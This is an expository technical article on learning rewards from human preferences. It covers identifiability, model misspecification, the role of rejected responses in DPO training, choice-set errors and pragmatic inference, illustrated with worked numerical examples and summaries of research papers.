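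Choices can also reveal how strong a preference is when they contain no random errors, if the chooser has to act without knowing the right answer. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) analyse decisions such as whether to treat an emergency patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having a heart attack, and 1 − c the loss from missing one. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)·c from treating and q·(1 − c) from not treating, so a doctor who minimises expected loss treats whenever q is at least c. A doctor whose threshold is 10% therefore regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

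Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, from log(2/δ)/(p·ε) decisions, where p is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If the patients' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. But if every diagnosis is certain, all doctors treat the same patients, so an observer cannot learn c from any number of decisions.

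The result extends to some doctors who decide badly. If a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, an observer who knows this can still recover c. An observer who has only a list of the information the doctor might be ignoring can also recover c, given more data and a further technical condition. But if the observer assumes only that the doctor comes close to the lowest expected cost, even unlimited data don't identify c.

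This requires knowing q for every patient, which is difficult. But the same reasoning suggests that raters reveal more about how much they mind a wrong answer when they choose between a confident response that may be wrong and a cautious one than when they can see which response is correct.

### Which rewards stay tied

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function when an agent acts over many steps. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing which behavior is best. Suppose a delivery robot gets 5 extra points for picking up a parcel and loses 5 when it delivers or drops it. If later rewards aren't discounted, the total for a complete episode stays the same, so comparisons between complete episodes alone can't show whether the extra points are there.

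| What people compare | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with logistic errors | Rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Complete episodes, with logistic errors | Shaping, and rewards for steps that no episode reaches |
| Clips of any length, without errors | At least the scale, and at most any change that keeps zero at zero and single steps in the same order; also rewards for steps that cannot happen |
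| Gambles over complete episodes, without errors | Scale, shaping, and rewards for steps that no episode reaches |

When raters compare clips with logistic errors, their choices determine both the constant and the scale of the reward, which seems to contradict what came before. The theorem fixes the scale by assuming that the rater's consistency is known. It fixes the constant by also allowing raters to compare a clip with an empty clip, whose reward is zero by definition. Chatbot raters normally have no equivalent of the empty clip. They also compare only responses to the same prompt, whereas the theorem for complete episodes allows comparisons between different starting points. Chatbot data therefore leave a separate constant undetermined for every prompt, while that theorem leaves only one overall.

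Choices involving gambles show how strong preferences are for the same reason the doctor's decisions do. Someone who prefers B for certain to an even chance of A or C must value B above the midpoint between A and C. We can infer this even if the person never makes a mistake.

Whether the ties matter depends on what developers do with the reward. If they want the best policy, meaning the best rule for acting, in the same environment where they collected the data, the ties in the table are harmless except for those left by error-free comparisons. The order of outcomes isn't enough when actions have uncertain results. Suppose an AI system can ask the user what they meant, which reliably leads to outcome B, or guess, which leads to A or C with equal probability. With rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, asking is better, by 2 to 1.5. With 10, 2 and 0, guessing is better, by 5 to 2. (With a fixed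 drift penalty, as in RLHF, scale matters too, as the cooking example showed.)

Two reward functions can be indistinguishable in training but value actions differently in a new environment. For example, an action might lead to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for these outcomes have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0, so we can't distinguish them by observing whether someone chooses the action. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely after deployment, the action is worth 1 on average under the first pair of rewards and 1.8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when data depend only on such averages, as demonstrations do, the inferred reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new environment behaves differently. Comparisons of actual outcomes are more informative because raters see each outcome separately, but they can't constrain the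 reward for anything that could never have appeared in the training environment.

### When the choice model is slightly wrong

So far we have assumed that raters follow the model. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which departures from an assumed model are harmless. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behavior instead of from comparisons. By one of their tests, an inferred reward is good enough if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A wrong model is harmless by this test exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for some reward that gives the same ranking as the true one.

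The Boltzmann rule tolerates a wrong value of the consistency parameter b, because a person with a consistency of 2 makes choices exactly as the model predicts for someone with a consistency of 1 and rewards twice as large. Skalse and Abate (2024) include this among their results on wrong parameters in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The rule tolerates a range of such mistakes, while a model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none.

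Real people won't match any model exactly, so it also matters how quickly the error in the inferred reward grows with the mismatch. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Something similar can happen with comparisons. If raters choose A over B 99.9% of the time, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is 6.9. If a few stray clicks lower that rate by 0.9 percentage points, to 99%, the gap falls to 4.6.

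Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a small error in the model can produce an arbitrarily bad reward, but their example requires a person whose behaviour is distorted at precisely the actions that happen to be in the data. They then rule out such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never causes them to switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

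average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

where the model error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and c (unrelated to the doctor's threshold) measures how sharply the behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. In experiments with grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, using both simulated biases and human players, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward.

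The bound is tighter when c is larger. For a single Bradley–Terry gap, c is the smallest value of P × (1 − P) over the gaps considered possible. If choice rates never go above 73%, c is about 0.2, and a model error of 0.01 limits the typical reward error to about 0.3. If they can reach 99%, c is about 0.01, and the limit rises to 1.4. For the constant k(x), c would be zero and the reward error would have no limit. Hong and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the data identify the reward.

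The bound is also of little use when the model is badly wrong. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule did far more damage than the irrational behaviour itself. One simulated person could look only a few steps ahead and walked to a poor reward nearby, unaware of a much better one further away. This choice would imply that the two rewards had similar values under the Boltzmann rule, but not under a model that included the person's short-sightedness.

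### Separating what people want from how they err

Researchers who want to include such mistakes need to know what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that researchers cannot learn both the mistakes and the reward from the same behaviour without further assumptions. Their argument has five premises.

1. A person's behaviour results from a reward R and a "planner" p, which stands for all the good and bad ways in which they turn what they want into action.

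2. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

3. For any reward whatsoever, some planner produces the observed behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and acts that way regardless. So behaviour alone rules out no reward, even if the observer can predict it perfectly.

4. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as possible. The person might want nothing and just happen to act this way. They might want only to do whatever they do, and succeed every time. Or they might want the opposite, and fail every time. Each explanation takes little more than a description of the behaviour itself. (Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation.)

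5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is more complicated, because it has to specify every bias and how strong it is.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an observer who favors simple explanations of people's behavior would infer the wrong reward. The observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which the paper calls normative assumptions, and observation can't supply them.

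In the sky example, if raters choose A 88% of the time, then b × gap = 2. The usual reading is that the gap is 2 and b is 1. But a gap of −2 and a b of −1 predict the same choices. In that case, raters prefer the vague answer but tend to choose the response they like less. The Bradley–Terry model excludes this reading by requiring b to be positive. That assumption is extremely plausible, but the choices don't establish it.

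The first three premises are hard to dispute once one agrees to describe people in terms of rewards and planners. The fifth is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. They point out that biases are numerous and hard to quantify, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. These points may show that the reasonable explanation is long. But human behaviour is complicated too, and if it does arise from certain wants and biases, describing those may be the shortest way to describe it. Even so, a preference for short explanations can't separate what a person wants from its exact opposite, because reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to an explanation's length.

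A common reply is that modest assumptions about human error are enough. The bound in Hong and colleagues supports this in one sense, since a roughly correct model of people's errors then gives a roughly correct reward. But it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that we can't tell from behaviour which model of errors is roughly correct. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient. They note that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, which suggests that people already share assumptions of this kind.

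The disagreement is about how much we have to assume and whether those assumptions are true. The doctor's case suggests that the content of an assumption matters more than how modest it sounds. We can infer the costs if we know which information the doctor ignores, but not if we know only that the doctor decides almost perfectly.

Evidence for such assumptions often has to come from something other than the choices themselves. For example, InstructGPT's raters would have made the same choices whether they valued hedged answers or were only following their instructions.

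## What the rejected response tells us

Every entry in a preference dataset includes a response that the rater rejected. The rater may have rejected it because it is bad, because it is worse than the other response, or because it lacks something the other response has. The Bradley–Terry model supports only the claim that it is worse than the other response.

### Bad, worse, or lacking something

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the rejected response may be excellent or dreadful. When Ouyang and colleagues split a ranking of nine responses into pairs, the second-best response was chosen in seven pairs and rejected in one, and the middle response was chosen in four and rejected in four.

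Calling a response bad requires a zero point between good and bad, which comparisons can't provide unless raters may also reject both responses. Even a thumbs-down on a single response may not provide one. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish an agent based on how well it does relative to their expectations. They therefore treat a punishment as another comparison between what the agent did and what the person expected it to do.

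The idea that a rejected response lacks something is more useful, because it would apply to responses that nobody has compared. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives the example of a person who prefers food A to food B. The person implicitly indicates a preference for certain ingredients or cooking methods, which a model can use to suggest similar dishes. But the preference itself only ranks A above B. A may have had better ingredients, or B may have been burnt. Similarly, a reward gap of 1 could come from a virtue in the chosen response, a fault in the rejected one, or many small differences that mostly cancelled out.

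If the rater is consistent, we can learn a little about other responses from a choice. The tutorial defines a strict preference as a relation with two properties. First, nobody prefers both A to B and B to A. Second, if someone prefers A to B, then for any third option C they prefer A to C, or C to B, or both. So no third response can be both as good as A and as bad as B. The choice still doesn't show whether B is good.

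### The same choice against different alternatives

Suppose someone asks whether they can take two common painkillers together. The chosen response is both brief and cautious, answering in one line and advising them to check with a pharmacist. An observer knows that the rater rewards either brevity or caution, but not both, and that a response with the rewarded trait gets 2 while any other gets 0. The observer initially considers the two traits equally likely to be the rewarded one. What the observer should believe after seeing the choice depends entirely on the rejected response.

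| Rejected response | Chance of this choice if brevity counts | Chance of this choice if caution counts | Belief in brevity afterwards | Belief in caution afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long but cautious | 88% | 50% | 64% | 36% |
| Brief but careless | 50% | 88% | 36% | 64% |
| Long and careless | 88% | 88% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, Bayes' rule gives 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50), or 0.64. In the last row, both explanations predict the choice equally well, so the observer learns nothing about which is right. The choice is still evidence that the rater cares about one of the traits. If the observer had also considered a third explanation, that neither trait matters, and had started with all three equally likely, the choice would have lowered the probability of the third from 33% to 22%.

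Traits that both responses share cancel out, just as the difficulty of the prompt does. This limits preference data for chatbots, because both responses usually come from the same language model. If that model is always polite, we can't tell from the choices whether raters care about politeness.

Jeon and colleagues measure how informative a question is by its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward across the possible answers. The observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. In the comparison with the long but cautious response, the brief response has a 69% chance of winning (the average of 88% and 50%). If it wins, the uncertainty falls by about 0.06 bits. If the long response wins, the observer's belief in brevity drops to 19% and the uncertainty falls by 0.29 bits. The average of these two reductions, weighted by how likely each answer is, is about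 0.13 bits.

Five independent comparisons of this kind yield about 0.48 bits, less than five times the 0.13 bits from one, because later answers partly repeat what earlier ones showed. If all five favor the brief response, belief in brevity reaches 94%.

A different pair can do nearly as well with a single answer. If the rater chooses between a brief, careless response and a long, cautious one, the answer moves the observer's belief to 88% one way or the other, which provides 0.47 bits. But Shubatt and Yang found that people struggle with this kind of trade-off. If the difficulty had the same effect as halving the reward gap, the answer would provide 0.16 bits, only slightly more than the easy comparison does.

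### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to many other kinds of feedback. They treat each one as a Boltzmann choice from a set of options, so what it means depends on the options the person turned down. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so whatever the robot was about to do was probably worse than stopping. Someone who tells a robot not to go into the water could have told it not to move at all, so they probably don't want it to stand still. If people could have walked across a carpet and it is still pristine, they probably avoided it on purpose.

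A person who demonstrates a task implicitly rejects every other way of doing it, so one demonstration can teach more than a single comparison can. In simulations on 25 × 25 grids, Jeon and colleagues found that it was better to ask for demonstrations at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and for comparisons later, to fine-tune. The drawback, again, is that the robot's designers have to guess the choice set.

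*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In one example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheaper and plainer but contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that this person likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

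To measure how much it matters when a robot is wrong about which options a person had, the researchers simulated a person demonstrating routes across four 20 × 20 grids, each with a goal in one corner and patches of lava. The person picked the best route from one set. The robot assumed the person had chosen from a different set, inferred the reward from that choice and planned its own route. The researchers define regret as how much less reward this robot earned than one that knew the true set, so regret is negative when the mistaken robot did better.

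| The robot's assumed set | Where the best option is | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | In both sets | 0.04 |
| Too large | In both sets | −0.04 |
| Overlaps the true set | In both sets | −0.001 |
| Too large | Only in the robot's set | 0.23 |
| Overlaps the true set | Only in the robot's set | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong set often made no difference to the robot's route. The results for sets that are too small and too large mirror each other because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns one case into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel on average if the person would choose the same option from either set and each mistake is as likely as its reverse. But in practice, some mistakes may well be more likely than their reverse. The average in the last row comes from 24 cases and depends on a few with very high regret,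 up to 24.7.

In those very bad cases, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. The person had only poor routes to choose from and took the least bad one. But that route was the worst in the set of options the robot assumed the person had, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava.

The same thing can happen with text. Suppose an email assistant offers a long reply and a very long one, and the user sends the long one. If the user likes brevity, a brief reply is worth 2, a long one 0 and a very long one −2. If the user likes length, the signs reverse. Before the user chooses, both preferences are equally likely.

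| Replies the developer assumes the user saw | Belief that the user likes brevity |
|---|---|
| Long and very long (correct) | 88% |
| Brief, long and very long | 50% |
| Brief and long | 12% |

Adding the brief reply to the true set removes the evidence, while replacing the very long reply with it reverses the evidence. This fits Freedman and colleagues' suggestion that designers err towards assuming too large a set. They offer it as an idea for future work, and their evidence comes from simulated people whose options the researchers mostly picked at random.

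Even in an ordinary comparison, a rater may not read both responses in full. Suppose the long but cautious answer about painkillers has its warning in the last paragraph, and a hurried rater stops before reaching it. To this rater, the answer seems long and careless, so choosing the other one is no evidence that they value brevity over caution. The observer assumes the rater read everything, so their belief that the rater values brevity more still rises to 64%.

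Developers also build pairs that no rater saw. For example, they may use an answer written by an expert or a stronger model as the chosen response and one from the model they are training as the rejected response. The developers have then assumed both the choice set and the choice. If the chosen response is worse than the rejected one, the pair trains the reward model to prefer the wrong one.

### What training does with the two texts

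The reward model's loss is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The loss has a slope of −σ(−gap) with respect to the chosen score and +σ(−gap) with respect to the rejected score, so training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally hard. The size of the push is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the chosen response is ahead by 2, and 0.88 when it is behind by 2.

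A reward model doesn't store a separate score for each response, so these pushes act on whatever it uses to compute scores. Suppose its score is just one weight times brevity plus another times caution, with both weights starting at zero. Each step then changes the weights in proportion to

σ(−gap) · [traits of the chosen response − traits of the rejected response]

If the rejected response is long but cautious, only the weight on brevity rises. If it is long and careless, both weights rise equally. The observer in the earlier example couldn't tell from that pair which trait mattered, but the reward model now rewards both. In effect, training treats every difference between the two responses as a reason for the choice. Other pairs can correct this only if the traits also vary separately in the data. The same problem arises in a neural network, though it has far more traits to adjust and doesn't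 adjust them all equally.

In standard RLHF, the chosen and rejected texts affect the language model only through the reward model. In DPO they affect it directly, and each training step moves its parameters in the direction

β · σ(−gap) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

where ∇ means the direction that increases a quantity fastest, and the gap is the one implied by the language model's probabilities. The two log-probabilities get equal and opposite weights, just as the scores did in the reward model.

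Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the rejected response can dominate anyway. The slope of log π is 1/π, so in terms of the probabilities themselves, the less likely response gets the stronger push. They use an example in which the chosen response starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1. The push on the rejected response is then four times as strong, and it grows as that response becomes rarer. The probability of the chosen response can rise by a factor of 2.5 at most, while the probability of the rejected response can shrink without limit. With β at 0.1, the loss takes these values:

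| Probability of the chosen response | Probability of the rejected response | Implied gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row has the lowest loss, although the chosen response has become half as likely as it was. Cho and colleagues also found that chosen responses became less likely when they trained a language model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, for 100 passes. The rejected responses' probabilities fell even more. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses that were neither chosen nor rejected must have become more likely.

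The shape of the loss allows the chosen response to become less likely during training, but doesn't fully explain why it does. Suppose a model has a separate adjustable score for each possible response and converts these scores into probabilities with a softmax. If a training step raises the chosen response's score by a small amount and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, the log-probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to 1 − π(chosen) + π(rejected), which is always positive, so training on a single pair never makes the chosen response less likely. Real language models share parameters between responses, and two answers to the same prompt often share phrases too, so making one less likely probably makes the other less likely as well. Training for a hundred passes over a small dataset may also exaggerate the effect.

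*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers a more benign explanation for why chosen responses can become less likely. When people judge responses by several qualities at once, training may need to make many different responses more likely. The best language model then spreads its probability more widely, so any particular chosen response may lose probability. In the paper's experiments, datasets for general instruction-following tended to fit this pattern. If this explanation is right, a drop in the probability of chosen responses isn't always a sign of failed training.

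Cho and colleagues treat it as a failure and propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and original probabilities. With an even mixture, the value in the example can't fall below 0.05, so suppressing the rejected response can reduce the loss by at most as much as doubling the chosen response's probability would. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, Bounded-DPO raised the score from 25.3 to 27.2 for the small model and from 72.7 to 74.3 for one with 7 billion parameters. The small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 27% to 30%. All three scores improved, but the researchers ran each setting only once, and IFEval has just 541 instructions, so differences of one or two points could be chance.

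### Does it matter how good the rejected response is?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that the chosen responses matter most. They used an 8-billion-parameter language model and two public collections of prompts, about 4,600 from Open Assistant 2 and 41,600 from UltraFeedback. They gathered five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a large reward model. In one series of DPO training runs, they paired the best response with different rejected responses. In the other, they paired the worst response with different chosen responses. The scores below are from AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, and are corrected for length. The model scored 12.7 before this training.

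| Chosen response | Rejected response | Score with Open Assistant 2 | Score with UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

With UltraFeedback, changing the chosen responses moved the score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected ones moved it by 2.9. With Open Assistant 2, the figures were 5.7 and 1.7. Pan and colleagues see no consistent trend in the effect of the rejected responses. But with UltraFeedback, scores on three of their five benchmarks fell steadily as the rejected responses improved, so there seems to be a small effect.

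Pairs of the best and worst responses also have the widest gap in quality, so the gap itself could be what helps. To test this, the researchers kept the chosen responses the same and swapped the rejected ones. Pairs with a wide gap scored only 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than pairs with a narrow one. When the researchers kept the gap roughly the same and improved the chosen responses, the score rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

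Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, suggest why a poor chosen response does more harm than a good rejected one. Suppressing a good response that happened to lose still leaves the language model many other good ones, but promoting a poor response that happened to win takes probability away from all the better ones. Poor responses can win because a rater who sees two bad answers still has to pick one. The choice shows only that the winner was better than the loser, but DPO makes the winner more likely as if it were good. In experiments with small language models, they found that poor texts hurt DPO more than they hurt RLHF with a separate reward model. DPO gave better results when they dropped any pair whose chosen response scored lower than what the language model could already write.

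Pan and colleagues also derive what DPO learns from unlimited data if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two sources:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · [P(y among chosen) / P(y among rejected)]^(1/β)

The formula holds whether or not the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It compares how often a response appears among the chosen and the rejected responses, so the rejected ones serve as a baseline. If 80% of the chosen responses are cautious, fewer than 80% of the rejected ones must be cautious for the data to suggest that raters like caution.

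The mix of rejected responses can change a lot with little effect on how often the trained model gives a good answer. Suppose β is 1, the starting model gives good, poor and terrible answers equally often, and the chosen responses are 90% good, 5% poor and 5% terrible. The trained model then gives a good answer 93% of the time whether the rejected responses are 20% good, 60% poor and 20% terrible or 20% good, 20% poor and 60% terrible. If only 60% of the chosen responses are good and the rest are evenly split between poor and terrible, the figure drops to 69% with either set of rejected responses. The rejected responses start to matter when they resemble the chosen ones. With the original chosen responses, good answers fall from 93% to 82% if half of the rejected responses are good and the rest are evenly split.

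So the two groups' findings are compatible. Cho and colleagues measured how far training moves the probability of each text, while Pan and colleagues changed the texts and measured how good the model's answers became. A rejected response can affect training strongly, and to much the same degree whether it is poor or terrible. The findings would conflict only if Pan and colleagues had found that the quality of the rejected responses greatly changes the result, or if Cho and colleagues had found that training reliably makes the chosen responses more likely.

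The influence of rejected responses also depends on where they come from. Pan and colleagues analyse a version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the model in training keeps producing new rejected ones. When β is small, the updates from these rejected responses nearly cancel out, because a model can't make all of its own responses less likely at once. The remaining update is close to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. In their experiments the two methods scored about the same, with 37.6 for this version of DPO and 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback. The dominance Cho and colleagues describe therefore applies to fixed datasets, where training keeps suppressing the same rejected responses long after they have become unlikely.

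Rejected responses still seem to be useful for training. DPO with the best and worst UltraFeedback responses scored 36.5 on the conversation test, and imitating only the best responses did almost as well. But DPO did better on instruction-following (77.4 to 74.1) and truthfulness (62.2 to 57.1). In another experiment, Pan and colleagues mixed in rejected responses from the model they were training, so that these made up 10% of the data. When the chosen responses were good, this raised the conversation score from 34.5 to 39.4. That was a larger gain than any from changing the quality of the rejected responses, so the source of a rejected response may matter more than how bad it is.

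These experiments also don't measure what a rater wanted, because a reward model ranked the responses and benchmarks were used to measure the results. When the best responses are much better than what the language model can write, copying them helps regardless of what the rejected ones are. But in the painkiller example, the chosen response was the same every time, and only the rejected one showed which trait the rater cared about.

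Developers get conflicting advice about which rejected responses to use. Won and colleagues note that some researchers recommend the widest possible gap in quality and others recommend minimal differences. Their own answer starts from the language model that developers want to end up with, π\*. If the chosen responses come from the starting model π₀, the ideal source of rejected responses produces each response y with a probability proportional to

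π₀(y) · [π₀(y)/π\*(y)]^β

This is Pan and colleagues' formula, solved for the rejected responses. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and developers want A 80% of the time. With β = 1, the ideal source of rejected responses produces A 20% of the time and B 80%. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it produces A 47% of the time and B 53%, which favours small differences between chosen and rejected responses. In the β = 0.1 dataset, A is chosen over B in 27% of pairs, B is chosen over A in 23%, and both responses are the same in the rest. Almost half of the pairs with different answers therefore label the better answer as rejected. Without these pairs, DPO would push A's share above 80%.

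## Inferring the reason for a choice

Two responses to the same prompt usually differ in many ways, such as length, accuracy, tone and layout, and the record doesn't show which difference decided the rater's choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) lists helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity among the things a rater may weigh, but the rater's judgment is recorded as a single label. People usually infer the reasons for each other's choices without effort, using background knowledge that the Bradley–Terry model lacks. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We guess that the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes earlier in the alphabet.

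### Features that rise together

Suppose a response's reward depends on only two features, length and informativeness, each multiplied by a weight. In most pairs, the more informative response is also the longer one. The table gives the predicted chance that a rater chooses the longer response under four sets of weights. Each heading lists the weight on length first, then the weight on informativeness.

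| Lead in length | Lead in informativeness | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | −1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 0 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |

Developers can't tell these weights apart by collecting more pairs like the first two. The choices even fit a rater who dislikes length but tolerates it to get the information. The third row is a controlled pair, in which the responses differ in a single feature. One response is a padded copy of the other, so each set of weights predicts a different result.

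The weights matter because the language model can learn to produce combinations of length and informativeness that were rare in the data. If the weights are 2 for length and 0 for informativeness, padding an answer raises its reward and making it more informative at the same length does not, whereas with weights of −1 and 3, padding lowers the reward.

In real data, length and informativeness aren't perfectly correlated, so enough comparisons will separate their effects. But if the differences in length and informativeness between the two responses have a correlation of 0.9 across pairs, developers need about five times as many comparisons to estimate the weight on length as precisely as if the differences were uncorrelated. (The factor is 1/(1 − 0.9²), which holds when most choices are close to even.) Controlled pairs are more efficient, but someone has to write them, and it is hard to change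 the length of a text without also changing its tone or emphasis.

### How many of the differences are relevant

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measured how much of the difference between chosen and rejected responses is the kind developers want a language model to learn. Their score for a pair is the distance-calibrated reward margin:

DCRM = [σ(reward gap) − 0.5] / (edit distance + difference in log-probability + 1)

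The reward gap comes from an existing reward model. The edit distance is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other. The language model assigns the log-probabilities to the two responses before training. A pair therefore scores highly if one response is much better than the other but the texts are otherwise similar.

The researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, name the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs per dataset. They counted 11 features as relevant, including helpfulness and truthfulness, and 21 as irrelevant, including tone and sarcasm. Between 56% and 65% of the differences involved a relevant feature, but only 36% to 43% both involved a relevant feature and favoured the chosen response.

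The trained models picked up both kinds. In one dataset, the chosen response always came from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. The stronger model used more emojis, and so did the language model after training on these pairs. This dataset also had the lowest average DCRM, and one of the language models trained on it got worse at general conversation.

Across datasets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with improvement on the AlpacaEval conversation test. When Huang and Goyal had five responses to each prompt from the same model, they picked the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the one with the widest reward gap. This raised a 1-billion-parameter language model's score from 19.4 to 21.7.

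Similarity alone isn't enough to make a pair useful, however. A larger model scored 12.6 before training, 14.8 after training on the most similar pairs, and 22.4 after training on pairs chosen with the full formula, which also includes the reward gap. The most similar pairs often differ in nothing that matters, and a controlled pair is useful only if it isolates a feature that someone might care about.

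Huang and Goyal, like Pan and colleagues, used a reward model to supply the preferences. They therefore measured whether training on the pairs teaches a model what developers want, not why a rater chose one response over the other.

### Literal and pragmatic readings

Another approach is to treat the rater as someone trying to communicate. In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners infer more than a speaker's words mean because they expect the speaker to be cooperative, for instance by giving enough information and keeping it relevant. If someone picks one of two flats and says "this one, it's quieter", we assume they didn't choose it for the rent.

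Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, define this kind of inference in steps:

1. A literal person does whatever serves their own objective.
2. A literal robot infers the objective by assuming that the person is literal.
3. A pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach a literal robot the objective.
4. A pragmatic robot infers the objective by assuming that the person is pedagogic. (Milli and Dragan call this robot pedagogic too.)

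In one example, a robot watches someone walk to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts out 50% sure that grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers its belief to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 33%. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because it assumes the person is pedagogic and would have walked on the grass if that were allowed.

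### Features that raters leave unmentioned

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, apply pragmatic inference to comparisons. In their main task, people judge mushrooms that differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. The full version asks three things about each pair:

1. Which mushroom is better?
2. For each feature, which mushroom's value is better?
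3. In the rater's own words, which features mattered for the decision?

The answers to the first two questions each go into a Bradley–Terry loss, and the researchers gave both losses equal weight. The method draws a pragmatic inference from the third answer. If the rater doesn't mention a feature, the method assumes that it was irrelevant and makes new pairs by swapping its values between the two mushrooms. For example, if a rater prefers a heavy green mushroom to a light brown one and mentions only colour, the method adds a pair in which a light green mushroom beats a heavy brown one. If the rater names two of the six features, the other four can be swapped in 15 combinations, so one answer produces up to 15 extra comparisons. These aren't independent evidence, because they all depend on the same inference.

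The same trick would separate length from informativeness. Suppose a rater chooses a long, informative answer over a short, uninformative one and says it was more informative. In the swapped pair, a short, informative answer beats a long, uninformative one. For any given weight on informativeness, the total loss on the two pairs is lowest when the weight on length is zero.

If a rater doesn't mention a feature, it may never matter to them, in which case a method could give it any value. Or the difference between the two values in this pair may not have mattered. Peng and colleagues make the second, more cautious assumption, so they only swap values that appear in the pair. This seems wise, because a rater who doesn't mention length when comparing answers of 100 and 120 words may still object to one of 1,000.

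In simulations where the answers were always correct, the full method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than any simpler version. Its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered, because there were more irrelevant features to rule out. The researchers also tested it on choices between flights with eight features, using descriptions that people had written for an earlier study. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of the features that mattered. Even with these messier descriptions, the method learned faster than a method that used only comparisons.

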